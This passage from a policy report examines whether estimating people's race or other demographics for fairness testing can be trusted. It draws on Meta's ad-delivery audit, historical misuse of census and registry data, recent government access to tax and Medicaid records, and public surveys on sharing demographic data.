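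Some of Guidehouse's standards were lenient. It treated 385 people as a large enough sample because that gives a margin of error of five percentage points, but that margin is as wide as the stricter variance limit. This matters little in practice because a random sample of 6,000 has a margin of about 1.3 points. Guidehouse separately examined the advertisements with very small samples and concluded that they couldn't have changed the outcome.

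Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement barred both sides from proposing a firm that had already worked for either of them on the case. Guidehouse could ask for any information it considered necessary to verify the targets, and a court could settle disputes over access. But the settlement required it to check only whether Meta had met the targets, not whether more people were seeing housing advertisements or what the system cost advertisers.

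### Buying the same advertisement twice

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and declared one of each pair to be about housing, which switches the VRS on. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing advertisements, so the researchers used six others, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions on average. They ran 36 pairs in total, with three audiences for each of the six advertisements and separate tests for race and sex.

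Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people it reaches, but it reports their region. The researchers therefore took names from North Carolina's voter file, in which voters state their race, and uploaded only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from others. If Meta reported showing the ad in one of the first regions, the viewer was Black. This avoids the errors of BISG, although regional differences could affect the results. Earlier studies had swapped the regions and found similar results, so the researchers skipped that step to save money.

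The racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs (83%) without the VRS, close to the 84.5% that Meta had to achieve for larger housing advertisements. The sample is small and none of the advertisements was really for housing, but the result suggests Meta might have come close to its target for sex without doing much. Guidehouse's figures can't rule this out, because they don't include advertisements delivered without the VRS.

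One weakness of the test is that the researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of all the advertisements that used the VRS. This assumes that the VRS works, because the variances would still have looked small if it had pushed every advertisement towards the same wrong mix. The test is therefore stronger evidence that different advertisements reach a similar mix of people under the VRS than that the mix is right. The average delivered share was 42% Black, although half of the uploaded voters were Black. The researchers attribute the difference to how many people in each group Meta could match to an account.

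The VRS had much less effect on job and credit advertisements, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product advertisement as a housing advertisement, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the VRS. This evidence comes from a single advertisement shown to three audiences, but it gives a reason to doubt that the voluntary version is as strong as the one the settlement required.

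### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, advertisements with the VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. This is probably because Meta's ordinary software selects the people who are cheapest to reach and most likely to respond, and the VRS makes it select others. The two copies in each pair had different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference in any one pair.

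For the hair product, the researchers counted how many people of each group the VRS gained or lost.

| Test | Change in people reached, first group | Change in people reached, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Race, audience 1 | Black −113 | White +165 |
| Race, audience 2 | Black −268 | White −36 |
| Race, audience 3 | Black −221 | White +41 |
| Sex, audience 1 | Women −78 | Men −13 |
| Sex, audience 2 | Women −202 | Men −126 |
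| Sex, audience 3 | Women −121 | Men −2 |

The VRS was meant to make this advertisement less concentrated on Black women, so it is unsurprising that fewer of them saw it. But in four of the six tests, fewer people in the other group saw it too. Researchers call this levelling down, because the groups become more equal while neither gains. If the same thing happened with housing advertisements, the variance would fall without anyone hearing about more homes.

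The settlement permits this because its targets are based on impressions, the number of times an advertisement is shown, rather than the number of people who see it. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have 100 impressions for each sex.

The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many impressions it receives. If Meta has to keep 81% of advertisements within the limit, it could meet the target while letting the largest 19% exceed the limit. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. The researchers don't claim that Meta did this, and political advertising may not resemble housing advertising. But Guidehouse had the number of impressions for each housing advertisement and could have checked whether the larger ones exceeded the limit more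 often.

As an alternative, the researchers split the $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for White men, White women, Black men and Black women. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. They conclude that Meta's choices caused the extra cost and that fairness did not require it. This is convincing for the voters in the test, whose race the researchers knew. To do the same, Meta would have to estimate its users' race and use those labels to assign each person to a campaign. The VRS doesn't give the bidding software anyone's label, so the cheaper alternative would carry a greater privacy risk.

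Imana and colleagues also criticise the noise that Meta adds, because it makes the figures harder to verify and gives Meta an excuse for any discrepancy. They seem to be wrong that Meta didn't share the privacy settings with the reviewer, Guidehouse, which notes that the agreement on the targets defines those settings. Their objection to the noise still has some merit, because anyone with a person's surname and ZIP code can calculate the BISG estimate that it is supposed to protect.

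### After court oversight

The Justice Department announced in 2023 that the court's oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The settlement binds Meta, and the court can enforce it, only during its four-year term. Unless the term was extended, Meta has since been free to weaken the VRS or switch it off.

Meta's public rules for advertisers don't show whether it has dropped the VRS. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, last updated in May 2026, still bars housing, job and financial advertisers in the United States from choosing an audience by sex or ZIP code. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only two modified sentences on a help page about these categories between 28 June and 1 August. But these rules limit what advertisers can choose, while the VRS affects whom Meta's own software selects. Meta could therefore drop the VRS and keep the rules, and advertisers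 might not notice because Meta never told them how the VRS changed their bids.

Researchers could check whether the system still works by repeating the paired test. If the racial variance were now as high for the copies declared as housing as for the undeclared copies, the system would probably be off or much weaker. The test needs no court order and no cooperation from Meta beyond selling the ads. It also covers different faults from Guidehouse's review.

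| Possible fault | Guidehouse's review | Paired advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Meta calculates the percentages wrongly from its totals | Would detect it | Would miss it |
| Meta supplies false totals | Would probably miss it | Might detect it, if small advertisements also had a high variance |
| Estimated race is often wrong | Could show only that the cut-off matters | Could detect a large effect, because voters stated their race |
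| The system leaves out the largest advertisers | Could detect it from the impressions, but the targets didn't require this | Would miss it, because the test budgets were tiny |
| Fewer people see the advertisements | Didn't measure it | Detected it |
| Meta uses estimated race for another purpose | Outside its task | Would miss it |

The fourth fault is the hardest for academics to test, because they can rarely afford a campaign as large as those of the biggest advertisers. To test for the last one, an investigator would need to inspect Meta's internal systems and records of who used the data. Airbnb would need the same kind of inspection, because its published booking rates would look the same whether it used its labels only for Project Lighthouse or for other purposes too.

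## How data collected for benign purposes has been misused

Outsiders usually can't see when an organisation starts using personal data for a new purpose (function creep), so it often comes to light only through lawsuits, journalists or archives. In 1942 the US Census Bureau helped the Army remove Japanese Americans from their homes, despite a law against using census answers to harm the people who gave them. This is one of the best-documented cases, but historians needed more than half a century to reconstruct it.

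### A promise that Congress took back

The 1929 census law allowed the Census Bureau to use people's answers only for statistics. According to Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion*, the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies sought access to individual records in late 1939. The Bureau's director opposed this, and the proposal failed early in 1940, partly because it might have discouraged people from answering that year's census. J.C. Capt became director in 1941 and began seeking the same access within days. Congress granted it in the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, after Capt arranged an amendment. This protection had depended on a law that Congress could change and on a director willing to defend it.

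The Army could start work on removing Japanese Americans before the law changed, because counts were enough. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes the Census Bureau's help. The Bureau published its first special table on people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 it gave the military counts for each census tract, and it supplied maps of how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. One of its most senior statisticians went to San Francisco to help with the removal. The government held about 120,000 people in camps, according to LAist.

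The Bureau apologised in 2000 for sharing the counts but maintained that it had never handed over names. In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer showed that it had. The Bureau had no record of the disclosure, so they searched its parent department's files and found memos about a request from August 1943. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data* (2007), the Bureau had given the Secret Service a list of 79 Japanese Americans in the Washington area. It did so in only seven days, and Seltzer told Scientific American, in *Confirmed*, that this speed suggested "a well-established path". The disclosure was legal at the time, and the researchers could not determine whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list.

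The disclosure of names therefore proves that the Bureau broke its original promise, but the counts are connected to much greater harm. Nobody can say how much harder the removal would have been without the counts.

### How a count can harm a group

Seltzer and Anderson use the term "mesodata" for statistics about areas so small that someone could use them to find members of a group, such as a count for one block rather than a national total. If 40 of the 50 households on a block are Japanese American, a soldier who knows only those two numbers has an 80% chance of finding one of them by knocking on a random door.

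Differential privacy offers little protection here, because it hides only whether any one person is in the count. If the added noise changed the block's count from 40 to 38 or 43, the block would be just as easy to target.

Publishing the results of a fairness test can reveal where members of a minority live. For example, a company that reports how often its app fails Muslim users in each postcode would normally also report how many users each rate is based on, so that readers can judge the margin of error. Those numbers show where Muslim users live. Reporting only on large areas avoids most of this risk, but could hide a problem in one town.

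Even public counts can cause concern. In 2002 and 2003 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security special tables on Arab Americans, some by ZIP code, drawn from data that were already public. The department said it needed them to choose languages for airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd". No harm to anyone from the transfer is documented.

Lists of individuals are even more dangerous. Before the German occupation, the Netherlands had completed a register for administration and social research that covered every resident "from cradle to grave". By early 1941 the head of the registration office had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti, which helped the occupiers arrest them. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The countries differed in other ways too, but Jewish refugees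 in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering. In Rwanda, the organisers of the 1994 genocide used a register that recorded whether each person was Hutu or Tutsi.

Estimation would make it harder to avoid registration in this way, because a person who leaves a question about religion or ethnicity blank still has a surname and an address. For example, few LinkedIn members have stated their race, but BISG can produce probabilities for nearly all members in the United States. Estimates contain more errors than survey answers, but they also cover people who chose not to answer.

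### Tax, health and wage records in immigration enforcement

Since 2025, US immigration authorities have obtained several kinds of records that other agencies had collected for their own work. The IRS normally has to keep tax records confidential, but in 2025 it agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. ICE requested the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS matched 47,289 of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*.

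The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the new policy in November 2025, in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*. In February 2026, FedScoop reported, the judge found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, in 90% of the matches, by disclosing addresses without confirming, as the law requires, that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, an appeals court kept the block in place in September and noted that unlawful disclosures would probably be difficult or impossible to remedy.

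In a separate case, the same appeals court allowed some of this sharing, holding that the IRS may disclose an address in response to a valid request for a non-tax criminal investigation, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. The unlawful disclosures are well documented, but there is less evidence of what they led to. ICE told the courts that it had not used the data to deport anyone, according to TaxProf Blog (2026).

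Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* reports that the government had told people who enrolled that it would not use their information for immigration enforcement. A court complaint by the National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group suing over the change, says the health department began sharing the data with ICE for that purpose in the summer of 2025.

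Twenty-two states also sued. In December 2025 a judge allowed the department to share basic details, such as addresses, about immigrants living in the country illegally. CT Mirror (2026) reports that, for those states, he barred the sharing of sensitive medical information and of any data about citizens and legal immigrants. The order set no limits for the other 28 states, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026), so a person's protection depended on whether their state had sued. *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that in September 2026 the judge clarified that ICE may not have data on immigrants with valid visas.

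The government defends the sharing as lawful. A Homeland Security spokeswoman said it would keep people who are in the country illegally from receiving Medicaid benefits, according to CBS News' *ICE can access some Medicaid information for deportation efforts after court ruling*. Critics fear that immigrant families will avoid medical care, which is plausible but less well documented than the broken promise.

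States collect wage records mainly to run unemployment insurance. In April 2025 ICE subpoenaed Delaware's wage records for 15 businesses, including workers' names, addresses and Social Security numbers. The state resisted for a year, lost in court and agreed in May 2026 to comply. This use of the records was not new, since Delaware had routinely answered such subpoenas before 2025, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). The state's attorney general called the subpoena "a fig leaf for naked racial profiling", according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Will Give DHS Subpoenaed Wage Records After Court Loss* (2026).

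A company that stores estimates of its users' race could receive a similar demand, and it might have to comply even if it had promised its users that it wouldn't. A company that deletes the estimates after each test, as LinkedIn says it does, would have none to hand over. But an agency that obtained the users' names and addresses could still estimate their race itself.

### Efforts against discrimination as a source of evidence

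Two cases from 2026, both involving the EEOC, are closer to fairness testing because the organisations had gathered some of the information to reduce discrimination.

The University of Pennsylvania held confidential listening sessions in March 2024 as part of its response to antisemitism. In 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which was investigating antisemitism there, demanded the names of staff who had taken part and notes from the sessions, according to a court filing by the AAUP (2026), a professors' association that opposed the demand. The agency also wanted lists of members of Jewish organisations and, according to *Federal Court Enforces EEOC Subpoena to UPenn in Antisemitism Probe* (Schoepp-Wong and Kreutzer, 2026), details of people who had received a survey on antisemitism.

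The University of Pennsylvania refused to identify people to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) without their consent and offered instead to tell all employees how to contact the agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania*. In March 2026 a judge ordered the university to comply, but did not require it to say which organisation each person belonged to. The university appealed, and in July the EEOC dropped the demand. The university says it disclosed none of the contact information, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration drops its subpoena seeking names of Jewish people at Penn* (2026).

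Opponents in this case feared that a government list of Jews would lead to harm, even though the agency's stated aim was to protect them. No such harm was documented. A fairness tester could face the same objection, because a list of a minority's members can be dangerous even when it is made with good intentions.

In the second case, Andrea Lucas, now the EEOC's chair, filed a charge in 2024 accusing Nike of discriminating against white employees. The charge cited Nike's published figures on minorities in leadership and its goal of 35% minority representation in its corporate workforce (Carrier Management, 2026). The EEOC then subpoenaed more data on the race and ethnicity of Nike's workers. In August 2026, it dropped a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena after Nike had complied (Insurance Journal, *EEOC Says Nike Complied With Subpoena, Drops Lawsuit*, 2026).

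Whether this is misuse is debatable, because enforcing discrimination law is a legitimate reason to examine workforce data. The investigation may or may not find that Nike broke the law. But the case gives reason to worry that records gathered to help one group can become evidence in a dispute about another, and that risk may discourage companies from keeping them.

### Ethnic labels and security numbers in advertising

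Facebook, now Meta, estimated its US users' "ethnic affinity" from their activity on the site, such as the pages they liked, and let advertisers use these estimates to choose who saw their ads. In 2016 ProPublica reporters bought a housing-related ad and excluded people with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity from seeing it. Facebook approved the ad within minutes. The company replied that affinity was not the same as ethnicity and that its rules banned discriminatory advertising.

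Investigators for Washington State's attorney general later created 20 advertisements that excluded ethnic minorities, and Facebook approved all of them. In a 2018 agreement with the state, the company promised to stop letting advertisers exclude ethnic groups from ads for housing, jobs, credit and insurance. The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019, and the company removed the affinity categories altogether in 2020. These tests show that advertisers could exclude people by estimated ethnicity, but they did not measure how many people missed a home or a job as a result.

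Facebook's affinity labels show that a company can profit from labeling people without claiming to record their true ethnicity. Facebook did not present the labels as a fairness measure, so this was not fairness data put to another use. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) cites the case as an example of the backlash that companies risk when people learn that software has guessed traits such as their ethnicity.

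The second Facebook case was a clearer example of function creep. The company asked users for a phone number to secure their accounts, for instance by texting them a login code. In 2018, academics found that advertisers could use these numbers to target people. They added a number to an account for security only, then used Facebook's advertising tools to check whether an advertiser who uploaded the number could reach the account.

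The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in July 2019 that Facebook had deceived users by not properly disclosing that it used phone numbers they provided for security to target advertising. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle this and other privacy allegations, without admitting them, and the settlement bars it from using such numbers for advertising. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 over similar allegations. In both cases users had a good reason to provide accurate information, and that accuracy also made the information valuable to advertisers. A company that persuades people to state their ethnicity for a fairness test faces the same temptation to use the data for advertising.

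Function creep can also begin with a well-meant decision. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* describes PATTERN, a tool that the US government developed in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, officials told the prison service to use it in deciding who could move to home confinement. The developers had not designed or tested the tool for that purpose.

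### Faces collected in the name of fairness

After studies such as Gender Shades found that face analysis worked badly for darker-skinned women, companies wanted more varied photos. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photos meant to help researchers make face recognition fairer. IBM had taken the photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and added estimates of age and gender and measurements of skin colour and facial features.

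That March, NBC News reported that IBM had not asked the people in the pictures for permission. The photographers had published the pictures under licences that allowed re-use, often years earlier, but their subjects had not agreed to any licence. One photographer, who had more than 700 pictures in the collection, said that none of his subjects knew their pictures were being used this way. IBM replied that it took privacy seriously, that only verified researchers could obtain the data and that people could ask to be removed. NBC found that removal was difficult because IBM wanted links to the specific photographs but had not published a list of them. Illinois residents later sued IBM under the state's biometric privacy law.

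In the second case, people did take part, but may not have known what they were agreeing to. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had offered people $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Google wanted the scans for a feature that unlocks a phone by recognising its owner. Several contractors said managers had told them to look for people with dark skin, to approach homeless people in Atlanta, and to describe the scan as a game or hide that they were recording. Google said it was collecting the scans so that the feature would work across skin tones and face shapes. It suspended the work and promised to investigate.

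The evidence about Google comes from the contractors' accounts, which are consistent but not an official finding. The IBM case is better documented because IBM had said where the photographs came from. In both cases, the alleged wrong was how the companies collected the data, so strict limits on later use would not have prevented it. Neither case shows that someone used a face scan against the person in it.

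Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* describes why this can happen repeatedly. People from groups that governments and companies have often watched may reasonably decline to share information, so the data contain too few of them. Developers then make a special effort to collect more from the same groups. Paying people properly and telling them what their data is for, as Sony tried to do with FHIBE, costs more but lets them refuse.

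### A sale to a new owner

A company's promises about customer data can also come into question when it runs out of money, because the data may be among its most valuable assets. Character.AI, whose users chat with artificial companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In November, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of the users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Such chats can reveal a person's health, religion or sexual orientation even if the company never asked.

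In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

The attorneys general were objecting to a risk. No misuse by the buyer is documented, and the sale still needed a court's approval when the company made that statement. But users who had confided in one company would soon have to trust another they had not chosen. The exception for minors also works only if the company knows which users are minors. If a 15-year-old had claimed to be 20 and the company had not noticed, their chats could be transferred with the adults'.

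The same problem would arise if a company sold its business along with a table of people's estimated race. Deleting the table before the sale would help only until the buyer made new estimates.

### Finding people in data without names

Companies often answer such concerns by removing names before they share or keep data. Others may still be able to re-identify a record, or work out whom it describes, usually by matching its details with what they already know about the person. Partnership on AI cites a 2019 study by Luc Rocher and colleagues, which estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

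Far fewer can be enough. Suppose 30,000 people live in a ZIP code, and a fairness tester's file lists each person's date of birth, sex, ethnic group and how the product treated them. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If people are spread evenly over these, the chance that someone shares a combination with none of the n − 1 others in the same ethnic group is

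(1 − 1/58,400)ⁿ⁻¹

This is about 60% for a majority of 29,700 people and 99.5% for a minority of 300, so a neighbour who knows a minority member's birthday could almost certainly find that person's row and read the rest of it.

Replacing the date of birth with the year leaves only 160 combinations. Each would contain, on average, about 186 members of the majority but only two of the minority. A precaution that works for most users can therefore fail for the people the test is supposed to protect. Airbnb's rule that several records must look the same guards against this, but it requires the company to blur the details of small groups more heavily, which makes it harder to measure how the product treats them.

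### When the label is wrong

When someone uses estimated labels to make decisions about individuals, each error can affect the person mislabelled. In Xin and colleagues' test on North Carolina voters, a list of everyone labelled Asian would have included about 8,900 people who had not described themselves as Asian, a third of the list. Correcting an average for such errors does not help anyone on the list, and the two-thirds who were labelled correctly would still be exposed to any misuse of it.

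The IRS estimated that it had wrongly answered about 2,300 ICE requests for tax records even though ICE had supplied incomplete address information. TaxProf Blog points out that the IRS may have given ICE the address of the wrong person, whom officers could then try to arrest. No such arrest has been reported, but the person would have little warning and might not know which record caused the mistake.

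A wrong label can also harm people even if no one misuses it later. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that labelling people without asking takes away their say in how others define them. Software that guesses gender from appearance often misclassifies transgender people, and it can't correctly classify non-binary people if it offers only two options. Overly broad categories also harm groups. Partnership on AI gives the example of Hmong Americans, many of whom face severe disadvantage that is hidden in the average for all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. A company that tested for fairness using only the broad category could wrongly conclude that its product worked for Hmong Americans.

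### Labels estimated for a fairness test

There appears to be no publicly known case in which an organisation estimated people's group labels for a fairness test and someone then used those labels against them. Facebook estimated its affinity labels, but for advertising. IBM estimated age and gender in the name of fairness, but the documented complaint was that it had used people's photographs without asking. In the census, tax and Medicaid cases, people had supplied the information themselves.

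The lack of known misuse is only weak evidence that estimated demographic labels are safe. Few companies have estimated them for long, and an outsider would struggle to notice if an employee copied the labels or another department used them. The Census Bureau's 1943 disclosure of 79 names to the Secret Service stayed hidden for 64 years. Researchers caught Facebook targeting ads with phone numbers people had provided for security, but only because its advertising tools let them test for it. Outsiders usually have no similar way to check how a company uses the labels from a fairness test.

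## Why an accurate estimate does not establish trust

A company that estimates its users' race for a fairness test asks them to accept three claims: that the estimates are accurate enough, that it will use them only for the test, and that it will act on what it finds. It can support the first claim with numbers. LinkedIn, for example, published evidence that its encrypted calculation gives almost exactly the right result, and researchers can check BISG against voter files. But this evidence would be the same if a company also used the estimates to sell advertising, or found a large gap and did nothing about it.

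More accurate estimates can make misuse more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 10,000 users belong to a religious minority. One method finds 65% of them but wrongly labels 7% of everyone else. The resulting list has 650 members of the minority and 630 other people, so if someone used it to harass the minority, about half the people they targeted wouldn't be members. A better method finds 95% of the minority and wrongly labels only 1% of everyone else. Its list has 950 members and 90 other people, so about 91% of the people on it are members, and only 50 members are missing.

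But a company can sometimes measure a gap more accurately without learning more about individuals. In the North Carolina voter test, BIRDiE used the same names and addresses as the threshold estimator and came much closer to the true gap.

### Rebuilding deleted estimates

Companies can respond to worries about misuse by promising to delete the estimates. Deleting BISG estimates shows restraint, but a company can make the same estimates again, because the census tables are public and any company that delivers goods or sends bills has its customers' names and addresses. LinkedIn, for example, makes new estimates for every test.

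Deleting the estimates still has some value. A thief won't find a ready-made list, and someone has to decide to make each new set, which gives colleagues a chance to object. Deleting survey answers is more useful, because a company that deletes a user's statement that she is bisexual or has epilepsy can't recover that information from census tables.

A company that never tests for fairness still has its users' names and addresses, so it could estimate their race at any time, just as a company that tests could rebuild its estimates. This weakens the objection that fairness tests create the danger. A test adds to the danger mainly by giving employees the software, the practice and a respectable reason to make the estimates.

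### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier describes trust as accepting that others could harm you but not expecting them to. Trusting people means counting on their good will, whereas merely relying on them may mean counting on their habits or fear. Kant's neighbours used his routine as a clock, and if he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. After someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers who no longer trust the people around them may still buy food there because guards deter poisoners.

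An accurate estimate gives people a reason to rely on a company's competence, but it isn't evidence of good will. Baier also points out that people trust someone with a particular thing. Her example is a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. He may mean well, but the parents had entrusted him only with the care of their child. A company would make the same mistake if it collected data on race for a fairness test and then used the data to recommend music it thought Black users would like. Such function creep can betray people's trust even when nobody intends harm.

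Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, defines privacy as the flow of information in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy. In her account, known as contextual integrity, whether a flow is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms for sharing it.

If a customer gives a shop her address for a delivery and the shop uses it to estimate her ethnicity, the shop has created a different kind of information for a different purpose, even if the estimate is right and never leaves the shop. Nissenbaum accepts some new flows of information because they serve the purposes of the setting better than the old ones did. A hospital therefore has a stronger case than the shop if it estimates patients' ethnicity to check whether its diagnostic software misses disease in some groups.

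Before trusting anyone, people should look for evidence of competence, honesty and reliability in the specific matter at hand, according to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work for Britain's national research assessment. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, O'Neill argues that people have to judge trustworthiness, and that trust is the response. By this standard, a company should not try to make users more confident without giving them better evidence. Checking estimates against known labels provides evidence of competence, but for evidence of honesty and reliability, people might look at what the company did with data it collected earlier.

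### What a company's record can show

Past misuse of data is evidence about a company's future conduct because the causes, such as the same managers, weak controls or profits from using the data, may remain. In an invented example, half of all companies are careful and half are careless. Each year, 3% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones misuse data. If outsiders learn that a company misused data this year, the probability that it is careless rises from 50% to 91%.

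A clean record may be much weaker evidence than a discovered misuse. If outsiders noticed every misuse, ten years without one would raise the probability that a company is careful from 50% to 96%. If they noticed only one misuse in ten, ten years without a discovered misuse would raise it to just 57%, but a discovered misuse would count as heavily as before. When misuse is hard to detect, people can therefore reasonably give more weight to one scandal than to many years without one.

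A bad record matters less once its causes are gone, but time alone doesn't remove them. Baier (1991) notes in *Trust* that incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will. If a company exposed data because an employee skipped a check, and outsiders can confirm that the software now enforces the check, they have good reason to discount the mistake. Facebook's use of phone numbers people gave for security to target advertising is harder to discount. The 2019 settlement bars the company from doing this again, so the episode is now weak evidence of how it will treat those numbers, but it is better evidence of how it will treat other data that advertisers would value, because the company still makes its money from advertising.

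An institution's past good conduct can also become an unreliable guide when its leadership changes. A new director of the US Census Bureau, for example, abandoned his predecessor's opposition to sharing individual records.

### Public attitudes to sharing and estimation

Most people in Britain say they would share demographic data for a fairness test. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, commissioned an online survey of 4,320 adults in June and July 2022. Respondents chose between sharing a characteristic so that someone could check a system for unfairness, and withholding it even if that made the check impossible. According to CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022), 69% would share their ethnicity, 68% their gender and 61% the region they live in.

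The wording may have raised these figures, because it mentioned the downside of refusing but not who would receive the data or what could go wrong. Interviewers also telephoned people with very little experience of digital technology, and only 47% of them would share their ethnicity. Just 69 people answered that question, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

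CDEI's *Demographic Data Study* reports a separate survey of 4,046 UK adults, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023. 65% said they would be comfortable giving demographic information to a third-party organisation for fairness checks, but only 36% would be comfortable with an organisation estimating their characteristics for the same purpose from data it already had.

These questions aren't perfectly comparable, because only the question about sharing mentioned a third party. But when people described their concerns in their own words, they often called prediction intrusive and worried about organisations using data without consent or leaking it. They also worried that predictions would be inaccurate. Better estimates would address only this last concern.

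The same people also chose between pairs of imaginary arrangements that differed in several features, which let the researchers measure how much each feature affected the choice. The table shows how people's willingness to share data depended on who would receive it.

| Recipient | How much more often people chose it than a large technology company |
|---|---|
| National statistics agency | 13.1 points |
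| University | 12.4 points |
| Regulator | 10.9 points |
| Non-governmental organisation | 10.7 points |
| Consumer rights organisation | 10.3 points |
| Technology start-up | 6.5 points |
| Private database on the person's own device | 5.4 points |

The differences between the top five are too small to rank them reliably, and CDEI's written summary puts consumer rights organisations first.

For estimation, the data used mattered most. People chose arrangements that used a photograph of their face 25.7 points less often than those that used their postcode. The difference was 18.4 points for social media activity and 7.8 points for full name. Preventing the organisation from identifying people made no clear difference to these choices, although removing identifying details made people more willing to share data themselves. This fits Nissenbaum's view that people care about where information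 comes from and how an organisation uses it, as well as whether it identifies them.

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) examines how job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR view voluntarily sharing data to test hiring software. The researchers recruited 833 people and analysed 795 responses. Participants rated how acceptable they found each feature of a test, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

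As in Britain, people's ratings depended on who would receive the data. Research centres received an average rating of 76.9 as a place to store the data, compared with 56.7 for commercial companies. Auditors and regulators averaged 73.6 as organisers of the test, compared with 63.5 for companies that develop hiring software. These ratings don't measure the percentage of people who would agree to share their data.

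Participants sometimes preferred broader use of their data. Using it only to evaluate hiring software scored 72.0, but using it to develop the software as well scored 78.5. He and colleagues suggest that people wanted their data to help make hiring fairer. If so, a promise to use data only for measurement may reassure people less than evidence that the company will fix the problems it finds.

The surveys differ on which groups are more willing to share. In CDEI's 2022 survey, people of Asian or mixed ethnicity, men, and younger people were less willing. In the European survey, non-white participants were more accepting of commercial companies storing the data than white participants were (60.9 against 54.0), and more accepting of developers running the test (66.6 against 61.5). A consultation described in the UK Statistics Authority's *How inclusive are the UK's current approaches to data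 collection?* found that distrust discouraged people from giving data, particularly in under-represented groups.

Differences in the samples and questions may explain some of this disagreement. He and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and required them to pass a short quiz on fairness testing and privacy protection before continuing. A company can't safely predict from these results how willing its own minority users will be.

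People's answers may also differ from what they would do. Participants in a study by He and colleagues ranked payment last among seven features of a test, but payment influenced them most when they chose between complete designs. Although 69% of people in CDEI's survey said they would share their ethnicity for a fairness test, only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race. The two groups live in different countries, and LinkedIn's members may have ignored the question for reasons other than distrust, but a company would probably get answers from fewer than 69% of its users.

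### Doubts inside companies

Some people who run fairness tests have similar doubts. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, mostly at technology companies and in the United States. One product manager said their company couldn't ask users about race because it already had a bad reputation for handling data, and imagined users replying, "How can I trust you with this?" Another practitioner's team had asked social media users whether they would share more demographic information to make search results more diverse. The users objected and wondered what the platform would stop showing them.

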